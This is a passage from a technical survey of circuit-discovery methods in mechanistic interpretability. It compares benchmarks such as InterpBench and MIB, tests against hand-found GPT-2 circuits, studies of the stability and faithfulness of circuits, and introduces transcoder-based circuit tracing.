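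The comparison with node-level probing is new information, because Conmy and colleagues had found the two methods about equally good. However, it is not entirely fair, because node-level probing doesn't score edges. The researchers counted an edge as selected whenever the method had selected the nodes at both ends, which adds false edges between circuit nodes that don't communicate directly.

How the researchers built the networks may also have affected the ranking. They found very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the networks until every intervention gave the right answer. ACDC doesn't use gradients, but subnetwork probing and EAP do, so those two might do better on networks with ordinary gradients. EAP-IG also uses gradients but did well, perhaps because it samples them at several points.

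### The MIB benchmark

The MIB benchmark can be used to compare a known circuit with ordinary language models. Mueller and colleagues followed the InterpBench procedure to train a network with six layers and four heads per layer to implement a prescribed circuit for the indirect object task. One part of the circuit finds the repeated name, a second passes on that information, and a third raises the scores of all the other names.

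The tests covered several methods besides EAP and EAP-IG. Exact edge patching replaces each edge's value in turn and measures the true effect. Node attribution patching applies the EAP estimate to single dimensions of a component's output. Information flow routes compares each component's output with the next component's input, without intervening. Uniform gradient sampling learns a switch for every edge.

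The table shows their results for the indirect object task. The first column of numbers is the AUROC on the known circuit, where higher is better. The other two are the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) on ordinary models, where lower is better. Brackets show which ablation each EAP method used when scoring edges.

| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
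| EAP-IG-activations (counterfactual) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP (mean) | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| EAP (optimal) | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP (counterfactual) | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| EAP-IG-inputs (counterfactual) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Node attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
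| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Surprisingly, exact edge patching has the lowest AUROC, even though it measures what the faster methods only estimate. Its score of 0.28 means it usually ranks a false edge above a true one. On GPT-2 small, however, it has the best CMD in the table. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have done badly in some tests because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. They also point out that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many. But EAP estimates the same single-edge effects and scored 0.73, so this can't fully explain the low score.

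The other methods also rank differently on the two kinds of score. EAP-IG-inputs did best overall on the ordinary models, but on the known circuit it only tied with information flow routes, which did poorly on the ordinary models. The ranking of the ten methods by AUROC on the known circuit has a correlation of about −0.1 with their ranking by CMD on GPT-2 small, so a method's rank on one barely predicts its rank on the other. Leaving out exact patching raises the correlation to about 0.3. When CMD is measured on Qwen-2.5 instead, the correlation is about 0.6 with all ten methods.

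The disagreement could come from the scores or from the networks, because the benchmark reports only AUROC for the known circuit and only functional scores for the ordinary models. Some of it probably comes from the ablations. Mueller and colleagues used counterfactual values to evaluate every circuit on ordinary models, and they expected this to favour methods that choose edges using the same values. EAP with mean ablation lacks this advantage, and its CMD on GPT-2 small is 0.28, compared with 0.03 for EAP with counterfactual values. AUROC measures only whether an edge belongs to the prescribed circuit, and mean ablation scored slightly better on it.

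The MIB results also disagree with those from the 16 InterpBench networks, where plain EAP was clearly the weakest method. In MIB, all three versions of EAP beat EAP-IG-inputs. A single known circuit is therefore not enough to rank methods, especially since random scores, which should average 0.5, came out at 0.44.

### The 2025 shared task and later work

Later in 2025, the organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, invited researchers to submit new methods to MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight circuit methods from three teams.

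One team combined existing methods. Its simplest version averaged the scores from EAP and both kinds of EAP-IG, another used EAP-IG-inputs to set the starting values for edge pruning, and a hybrid averaged all four sets of scores. A second team noticed that an edge could help on some samples of the data and hurt on others, so it repeatedly resampled the data and discarded edges whose effect kept changing sign. The third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of separate edges.

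The hybrid did best at finding parts that promote the behaviour. Its integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) for the indirect object task on GPT-2 small was 2.43, compared with 2.30 for exact patching, the best earlier method. The second team's method did especially well on CMD, where lower is better, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1 it scored 0.45, worse than plain EAP's 0.09. The path method scored 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.57 on Qwen-2.5. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method was clearly best overall and that the best choice depends on which score is used.

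They report no AUROC on the known circuit for any of the new methods, so it is unclear whether these methods find more of the right edges or are only better at finding sets of edges that reproduce the behaviour. On GPT-2 small, several methods already had a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03, which left little room to improve that metric.

In mid-2026 Bayat Makou and colleagues still named Tracr and MIB as the standardised benchmarks for circuit discovery. Researchers also still use older standards. For example, *IBCircuit* (2026) compares a new method's choices with circuits found by hand in GPT-2 small. *CircuitKIT* (2026) combines thirteen discovery algorithms and six kinds of evaluation in one software library with links to benchmarks, which should make it easier to test more methods on the same networks.

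### Explaining the parts of a known circuit

All of these tests measure whether a method finds the right parts, but researchers also want to know what the parts do. Known circuits can help with this too, because the program specifies what each part does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 InterpBench networks to build the benchmark AgenticInterpBench. It contains 163 components, each with a short description and one of five labels, such as "indicator" for a part that detects a property or "aggregator" for one that combines information across positions.

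The researchers tested language models as agents that could write and run their own experiments. Each agent received the circuit and some example inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. It examined one component at a time, proposed what the component did, and designed an intervention to test the proposal. If the proposal failed, the agent could try again, up to three times in all.

| Model | Correct labels | Quality of component descriptions | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran without errors |
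|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Two language models graded each description, and the researchers kept the lower grade. These grades agreed well with those of human judges on a sample. The labels are fairly easy to guess, because 72 of the 163 components are "mappers" and an agent that always gave that answer would be right 44 percent of the time. The descriptions are harder, and the best model averaged 0.59 out of 1.

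Most failures came from the tests, not the initial ideas. In a sample of 17 components, the three stronger models' proposals nearly always fitted their observations, but some of their experiments covered only part of the proposal and others crashed. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest experiments, but almost half of its attempts to run code failed. Even so, skipping the tests lowered the share of correct task descriptions from 83 to 69 percent for Gemini and from 75 to 65 percent for Claude.

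An agent can describe a network's task correctly without testing that description on the network. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, without prescribing a procedure. It described the tasks as accurately as their own system did with the same language model, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it only observed the network, and in the other four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

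### How far the results apply to ordinary models

Each InterpBench network performs one small task, while a language model performs many with the same parts. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their networks have too few features to show superposition, so they didn't test sparse autoencoders on them. They suggest training networks that each contain many circuits. Their tests also treat each attention head as a single unit, because the training doesn't specify how the computation within a head is split between finding the right positions and copying information from them.

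Khan and colleagues also tried three of the agents on a larger model, Llama-3-8B, using ten components that earlier researchers had linked to adding three numbers. They worked out the correct descriptions themselves, using interventions. Claude got eight right and two partly right. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions for the small networks, got seven wrong. It often inferred that a component caused the answer because the component's activity was correlated with the answer. Ten components are too few for a firm ranking, but success on the small networks didn't guarantee success on Llama.

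A more basic objection is that the known circuits may be incomplete. When Gupta and colleagues set parts to zero one at a time, at least one unmapped part affected the output in eight of the 16 networks. In the worst case, a network that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing a typical unmapped part changed 75 percent of the answers. The researchers say this may mean that the circuits "are not entirely true", but note that many researchers consider this method, zero ablation, unreliable. The strictness loss allows an unmapped part to contribute a constant, which zeroing removes.

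But mean ablation, which preserves such constants, also caused problems. When the researchers applied it to all the unmapped parts at once, accuracy fell below 85 percent in half of the networks. It fell to 63 percent in a network that only has to copy its input. In the network that computes the fraction of x's, no answers stayed within 0.05 of the original. Most stayed within 0.25, but that is a large error for a number between 0 and 1. The prescribed circuit would fail this test of faithfulness even though researchers had trained the network to use it.

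Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the unusual internal states that arise when many parts change together, and they expect such states in realistic models too. Another possible cause is that training with the strictness loss changed only one unmapped part at a time, so two unmapped parts could back each other up without penalty, like the two paths into an OR gate. For 69 networks added later, the researchers changed a random half of the unmapped parts together to discourage such backups. The comparison of discovery methods used the earlier 16 networks.

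Gupta and colleagues respond to doubts about realism mainly by arguing that a method that can't find the correct circuit in such simple networks won't give faithful results in state-of-the-art models. This is plausible, because a small network with one task should be an easy case. For the same reason, success on the benchmark doesn't predict success on harder cases. Even a failure may have causes that don't apply elsewhere, such as the very small gradients in these networks. Exact edge patching scored worse than chance on MIB's known circuit but produced some of the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small. The known circuit may be a poor guide to ordinary models, or exact patching may have found a faithful circuit made of the wrong edges, since nobody knows the true edges in GPT-2 small.

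## Tests against circuits found by hand in pretrained language models

Nobody designed the circuits in GPT-2 small, so researchers often check the circuits that discovery methods recover there against reference circuits found by hand. The two they use most identify indirect objects and compare years.

### The two main reference circuits

Wang and colleagues found their circuit for indirect objects by working backwards from the output. They replaced the signal along one path at a time with its value from a sentence with three different names, and looked for heads that directly changed Mary's lead over John. They then looked for the heads that influenced those heads, and continued back towards the input. They sorted the 26 heads they found into seven roles:

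| Role | Heads | Job in the Mary and John sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that copy to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Send information about the repeated name to the last word, so that later heads attend to it less |
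| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" from the last word and copy the name to the output |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name when the name mover heads are disabled |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |

The evidence for these roles comes from the heads' weights and attention patterns as well as from ablation. To test the name mover heads, for example, the researchers passed the internal representation of a name through each head's output weights. The same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

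Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien described the other main reference circuit in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023). They gave GPT-2 short prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which should end in a number above 41. They measured the total probability of the endings 42 to 99 minus that of 00 to 41. For the corrupted prompts, they changed the first year to one ending in 01, which makes almost any ending acceptable. They found that attention heads in the middle layers carry the first year to the end of the prompt, where the last few MLP layers raise the probability of later years. They supported this by patching paths and reading the MLP layers' outputs directly as scores for each year.

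Both circuits reproduce the network's answers well. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) expressed them as 963 edges for indirect objects and 235 for greater-than, and replaced the value of every other edge with its value from another prompt. The indirect-object circuit chose the same name as the full network 99 percent of the time, and the greater-than circuit chose a valid year 99.7 percent of the time. But a hand-found circuit of 24 edges for completing Python documentation, in a small four-layer model, agreed with its network only 34 percent of the time, so a discovery method that disagrees with that circuit may well have found a better one.

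### How much the score depends on the test

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit kept 87 percent of Mary's lead. They had ablated whole heads, except at the word positions where the circuit uses them, with averages from about seven sentences per template. Miller and colleagues varied these choices and found that the score changed a great deal:

- Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised it substantially.
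- Ablating at every word position lowered it.
- Using values from a single other sentence instead of an average tended to lower it.
- Averaging over more sentences raised it.
- Sentences that begin "John and Mary" and then repeat John scored higher than those that begin "Mary and John".

The circuit's original description specifies both edges and word positions, so the most appropriate test ablates edges at specific positions. The median score in that test was well above 100 percent. Miller and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues might have chosen different edges if they had seen scores like these.

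The score even depends on whether the leads are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose Mary's lead on two sentences is 4.0 and 0.1 in the full network, and 3.0 and 0.5 in the circuit. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the full network's gives 85 percent. Dividing sentence by sentence gives 75 and 500 percent, which average 288 percent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower score on their circuit too. Miller and colleagues found a few single sentences with scores of tens of thousands of percent.

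Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that such extremes are mostly harmless. They calculate relative error by dividing the change in the circuit's output between a corrupted and a normal prompt by the change in the full network's output, then measuring how far the result is from 1. If a circuit's output is off by 0.05, the relative error is 0.1 on a prompt where the full network's output changes by 0.5, but 20 on one where it changes by 0.0025. In one of their examples, the relative error was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 edges but rose to about 80 when they allowed more edges. Across prompts, the largest relative errors tended to occur where the full network's output barely changed, and the absolute errors there tended to be smaller than elsewhere.

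They also explain why weak responses lead to high relative errors. The most important edges contribute much more when the network responds strongly, while the minor ones contribute about the same amount either way. The minor edges that the circuit omits therefore make up a larger share of the total when the response is weak. This accounts for the extreme scores, but Miller and colleagues also found that scores for the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points. A circuit that averages 87 percent may still poorly describe what the network does on many ordinary sentences.

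Some choices in a test have no correct option. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with the compiled network that computes the fraction of x's in a text. Its edge for token positions belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as correct but searched for the circuit using replacement values from other texts. Miller and colleagues used the list of edges that the network needs under that kind of replacement. They also adapted two of the three discovery methods, which had scored whole nodes, to score edges as ACDC already did. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly. The earlier failures had come from a mismatch between two ablations, even though the network's program was completely known. The same mismatch can arise with a hand-found circuit, where it is harder to notice. For example, zero ablation tests whether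 the indirect object circuit includes the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation preserves that mechanism's effect whether or not the circuit includes it.

### Overlap with a reference, and stricter tests

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. Circuits from both methods shared most of their components with the reference circuits, and earlier researchers had taken such overlap as good evidence for EAP. But when Hanna and colleagues ablated everything outside each circuit, EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful than EAP's on many of the tasks. They concluded that measuring overlap cannot replace testing faithfulness.

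*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied stricter statistical tests to six published circuits. The tests checked whether a circuit performs as well as the full network, whether the network loses the ability without it, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. Only the two circuits that researchers had compiled into networks did well on all the tests. The four from trained networks, including those for identifying indirect objects and for greater-than comparisons, met the requirements to varying degrees.

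In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso looked for the inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from the full network's. The circuits for indirect objects and Python documentation failed badly on some ordinary inputs from their own tasks, so a good average score doesn't guarantee that a circuit describes the network on every input in its task.

Much of the work from 2026 builds on these results by studying why the circuits and their scores vary so much, particularly whether the cause is the discovery method, the choice of prompts or the network itself.

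### Repeating the same search

Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to find 75 circuits for one copying task. A model sees a random sequence of words such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and should predict D. All the words in a sequence came from one of four groups, ordered by how common the words were in the models' training data, or from a mixed control group. The researchers ran ACDC on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three separate sets of sequences for each of the five word groups.

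The circuits seemed to depend slightly on how common the words were. In the largest model, two circuits for the same group of words shared 38.5 percent of their combined edges on average, compared with 36.6 percent for different groups. The difference was statistically reliable in all five models. Someone who compared only the lists of edges might conclude that the model uses different mechanisms for rare and common words.

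The researchers found little evidence of this when they tested what the edges do. They started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found for only one group of words. In the largest model, these extra edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that group and 73.3 points on the others. In every model except the smallest, edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed 99 percent of the gap between the common edges and the full circuits. The researchers also copied internal activations from runs on one group of words into runs on another. In the same four models, the output followed the copied activations at least 94 percent of the time.

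Circuits also varied when only the sequences changed. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of the edges appeared in all three circuits for the same group of words. Yet a circuit found on one set of sequences did almost exactly as well on another. Many edges are nearly equal in importance, so a small change in the data can affect which ones ACDC keeps.

To check that the test could detect a difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules. After one cue the model had to copy from the prompt, and after another it had to recall an answer from memory. In six models, a separate ablation test confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule shared 79 percent of their edges, while circuits for different rules shared 21 percent. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms,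 at least when they are as distinct as these.

Relatively high overlap can also mislead. In Pythia-160M, EAP-IG and ACDC circuits of the same size shared 42 percent of their combined edges, more than the largest model's circuits shared with each other. But the EAP-IG circuits got only 15 percent of the copying examples right, while the ACDC circuits got 92 percent.

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the extraction is unstable and that several small circuits can explain the same behaviour. Their results are also consistent with a network that contains several independent pathways, but they say proving this would require targeted ablations of several circuits. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", gave similar results. The circuits' edges aren't tied to word positions, so the study couldn't detect a model using the same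 edges at different positions for rare and common words.

### Improving the method

If some of the instability comes from the method, a better method should reduce it. Wu and colleagues traced part of the problem to how EAP-IG weights its gradients. EAP-IG scores an edge's signal $a$ by multiplying its total change by the average slope of the output $M$ over $K$ steps from the corrupted prompt to the normal one:

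$$I_{\mathrm{IG}} = \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}$$

This gives every step the same weight, although the signal may change much more in some steps than in others. Their own method, CEAP, instead multiplies each slope by the change during that step:

$$I_{\mathrm{Cond}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\left(a^{k+1} - a^k\right)$$

Suppose a signal goes from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and to 1.0 in the second. The output rises with the signal up to 0.9 and then stays flat, so the true effect is 0.9. EAP-IG gives a score of 1.0 × (1 + 0)/2, or 0.5, while CEAP gives 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1, or 0.9. EAP-IG would therefore wrongly rank an edge with a steady effect of 0.6 above this one. Wu and colleagues prove that when an output is a sum of separate branches, their score always ranks the branches by the size of their true effects,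 which the corresponding EAP-IG score doesn't always do.

CEAP and EAP-IG were both tested on two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia, using the indirect object, greater-than and subject–verb tasks. For each task, four sets of 1,000 prompts were drawn from about 10,000, and the resulting circuits were compared. CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other at least about as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more, and they were about as faithful. This supports the view that the method causes some of the variation between circuits. But the proof covers only simple sums, and a more stable method isn't necessarily more accurate, since it could make the same mistake every time.

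### Changing the wording

Rephrasing the prompts had a much larger effect. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped a lot, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Circuits showed a similar dependence on templates in the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, and in Pythia-160M.

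Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, and that nobody may ever find a complete circuit for a task because there are countless ways to phrase it. The copying experiments show that low overlap alone doesn't establish this. Wu and colleagues do give one example of a functional difference. They tried to use a circuit from one sentence to make the model favour plural verbs in another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

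In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested the idea more directly by checking whether a circuit for one version of a task works on another. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, changing the grammar, the difficulty or the subject matter. For example, some indirect object sentences had three people instead of two, or letters instead of names. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and counted a transfer as failed if the loss of faithfulness exceeded the random variation between samples.

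| Task | Pairs of versions | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding which object is in which box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

In GPT-2 small, circuits did not transfer in both directions for any of the seven pairs of versions of the indirect object task. Rai and colleagues didn't test the circuit found by hand, but it was derived from fifteen templates that all involve two people, so there is little reason to assume it covers the other versions.

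Some of the failures to transfer were large. One version of the box task asks about the first object in a list, and another asks about the eighth. In Qwen, the circuit for the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own version but only 0.27 on the other. A one-way transfer might mean only that one version needs everything the other needs and something more. The pairs where neither circuit transferred are the best evidence for different mechanisms, but there were only seven. Overlap was again a weak indicator of function. The median was 54 percent for pairs that transferred both ways and 55 percent for those that transferred one way.

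A faithful circuit can also combine mechanisms without any sign of it in the score. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box task in equal numbers and searched for one circuit in Llama, using 5 percent of its edges:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on the box task |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Box task only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
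| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The separate circuits fail on each other's tasks, but the mixed circuit does well on both. It shares 15 percent of its edges with only the addition circuit, 55 percent with only the box circuit and 28 percent with both, while 2 percent appear in neither. Researchers who thought they were studying one task could therefore mistake such a mixture for a single mechanism.

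To avoid this, Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. They used EAP-IG to score the edges on each prompt, then grouped prompts with similar important edges. For the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, this mostly separated the two versions, even though the algorithm wasn't given the version labels. In four of the seven, the groups' circuits then worked on clearly different versions. With random groups, this happened in two. For the other pairs, the grouping was not consistently better than chance, so it is useful mainly where the differences are large.

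### Testing circuits on other tasks

A circuit that appears on every prompt may still reveal little about a task if it is just as important for every other task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests for this in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, on six tasks that include addition, logic, indirect objects and science questions. The researchers selected the top 10 percent of parts on each of 1,000 prompts per task, and defined the task's circuit as the parts selected on at least half of the prompts. They did this for whole components (heads and MLP layers) and for single MLP neurons, using EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the ordinary gradient with a different way of tracing importance back through the layers.

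Consistency is the share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, the researchers compared the accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit with the average accuracy lost from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

| Circuit made of | Method | Median consistency | Extra loss from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
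| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Component circuits were stable from prompt to prompt, but ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task nearly as much as ablating its own. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but changed with almost every prompt. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B gave similar results to neurons, so using smaller and supposedly more meaningful parts didn't produce circuits that were both stable and specific.

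The size of the circuits explains part of this result. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, including 26 MLP layers, and a circuit for one prompt contains about 23 components. EAP-IG's circuits in the two Gemma models consisted almost entirely of MLP layers, so each had to include most of the model's MLP layers, and circuits for different tasks were almost certain to overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were MLP layers. These layers probably do general work that every task needs.

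The choice of method also mattered more than the choice of task. The component circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks shared 56 percent of their combined parts on average, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task shared only 23 percent. The main contrast between components and neurons held for both methods, and it held when the researchers used mean instead of zero ablation. But whether a particular head belongs to "the circuit" for a task may depend on which method a researcher used.

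### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

All of these studies use faithfulness to find circuits, judge them, or both. Geng and colleagues asked whether faithfulness can be used to tell which of two existing circuits is better. They compared only circuits of the same size, so that a circuit couldn't score higher just by including more of the network.

They gave each circuit two scores. Its faithfulness, $F$, is the negative of the average KL divergence between the full network's output probabilities and the circuit's, so a higher score means a closer match. Its behavioural score, $Q$, is the share of answers that agree with the full network's on 100 separate prompts. For greater-than, $Q$ counts valid years instead. The researchers always measured $Q$ under resampling, but varied the ablation used for $F$. A pair is misranked if $Q$ is higher for circuit $B$ but $F$ is higher for circuit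 $W$:

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B)$$

The first experiment used no discovery method. It started with circuits found by hand for four tasks in pretrained models and the known circuits in ten InterpBench networks. It then replaced anywhere from one part to 75 percent of each circuit's parts with parts from outside the circuit. When both scores used resampling, faithfulness misranked 4.4 to 7.8 percent of the pairs of altered circuits in the pretrained models and 0.7 to 16.3 percent in the InterpBench networks.

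Zero ablation often made the rankings much worse. For greater-than, the share of misranked pairs rose from 4.4 to 53.4 percent, about what guessing would produce. In one InterpBench network, altered circuits ranked above the known one in 72 percent of comparisons when faithfulness was measured with zero ablation, even though their share of matching answers was 61 percentage points lower on average. But when the hand-found indirect object circuit was compared with altered versions, zero ablation misranked only 3.9 percent of pairs, while mean ablation misranked 33.9 percent.

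They then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits each method found. Edge-SP is the version of subnetwork probing that learns a switch for every edge. The table gives the share of pairs that faithfulness misranked on the four tasks in pretrained models. Brackets show, in percentage points, how much lower $Q$ was on average for the circuit that faithfulness wrongly ranked higher.

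| Method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

With resampling, faithfulness therefore ranked the behaviourally worse circuit higher in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs. A score unrelated to behaviour would misrank about half, so faithfulness is informative but far from reliable. Changing the formula didn't help much. With resampling, faithfulness misranked 18.0 percent of all these pairs when based on KL divergence, 16.4 percent when based on the difference in logits, and 17.6 percent when based on the difference in probabilities.

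Most of the losses under resampling were small. On the indirect object task, each circuit gave 300 answers, from 100 prompts each tested with three sets of replacement values. A loss of 1.1 points is about three answers, and the main comparisons did not require a minimum difference, so some of the misranked pairs may be near-ties whose order would change on new prompts. But in the experiment with altered circuits, 333 of the 2,879 pairs misranked under resampling in pretrained models had a loss of at least five points.

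### Restoring the network's own signals

Geng and colleagues suspected that ablation itself causes many of the misrankings. Ablation replaces the signals that a circuit's parts receive from outside the circuit, a change in the circuit's surroundings that they call context distortion. A part may then compute something different from what it computes in the unaltered network. A circuit that is less disrupted by the replacements can therefore score higher without being a better description of the network.

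To test the explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs, half from pretrained models and half from InterpBench. In each pair the loss was at least 0.5 points, and faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher on both sets of prompts. They recorded the signals in the unaltered network and put some of them back on edges outside the circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged. They grouped these edges by the component each one led into. For each pair they tried up to 50 random selections of groups, ranging from 80 percent of the available groups down to 5 percent. A selection succeeded only if it reversed the ranking on both the prompts used for the search and separate prompts.

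Restoring signals reversed the ranking in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 in which the replacement values had come from real prompts, so natural values can also disturb a circuit. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 percent of the groups was enough, typically the signals into a single component. The preference for the worse circuit often depended on a few signals that neither the researcher nor the discovery method had counted as part of the mechanism.

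This is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to the wrong preference in these cases. It doesn't show how often this happens in general, because the researchers chose cases that were persistent and not too close, and gave each one many chances to succeed. They also warn that restored signals may give a circuit information it couldn't have computed itself, so they use restoration to diagnose a problem and don't propose it as a new measure of faithfulness.

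The behavioural standard has its own weakness, because $Q$ is also measured in an ablated network. If resampling distorts the circuit's surroundings, it affects $Q$ too. The circuit counted as better in a pair is the one that gives more matching answers under resampling, which isn't necessarily the one that the unaltered network uses. When the researchers measured $F$ with mean or zero ablation, a misranking may only mean that two ablation methods give different results, as they did when Miller and colleagues tested the indirect object circuit.

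Even when both scores used resampling, they measured different things. Suppose the full network gives Mary 51 percent and John 49 percent, and a circuit reverses the two. The KL divergence is only 0.0008, but the answer changes. On another sentence, the network gives Mary 90 percent and John 10 percent, while the circuit gives them 60 and 40. The answer stays the same, but the divergence is 0.23. A circuit that makes the first kind of error can therefore score better on $F$ than one that makes the second kind, but worse on $Q$. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and also that a circuit can match the network's answers without being its mechanism. Part of the gap they found may be between two reasonable scores rather than between a score and the network's true data-flow.

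## Tests of circuits traced through a replacement model

Most of the circuits in the earlier tests treat each MLP layer as a single node. To get finer circuits, researchers can train a more readable imitation of the MLP layers, called a replacement model, and trace signals through that instead. People can follow the steps in the resulting circuit, but the original network may not take the same steps.

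### How circuit tracing works

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version of the replacement model, which relies on transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing an activation. Only a few of its features are active at a time.

A per-layer transcoder imitates a single layer. In Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{\ell'}$ lists the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$, the imitated MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

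$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the vectors that those features write to layer $\ell$. Training reduces the difference between the imitated and real outputs, and a sparsity penalty keeps the number of active features low. Anthropic trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the small model averaged 88 active features per token, with a reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. For Haiku, the figures were 235 features and 21.7 percent.

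When researchers replace every MLP layer with the CLT's imitation, errors build up from layer to layer. The 18-layer model with these replacements chose the same next token as the original in 50 percent of test cases, which excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80 percent confidence. To study a particular prompt, researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which adds back the exact difference between the real and imitated MLP outputs at every layer and position. They also freeze the layer normalisation divisors and the attention patterns, which determine how much each position copies from each earlier one.

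With these fixed, features affect each other linearly. The input to a feature $t$, before its activation threshold, is a sum over earlier nodes $s$:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier node and $w_{s \to t}$ is the fixed strength of the connection. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Suppose a feature that promotes "DAG" receives 3 from features for "Digital", 2 from features for "Analytics" and 1 from leftover error. The features for "Digital" then supply half of its total input of 6.

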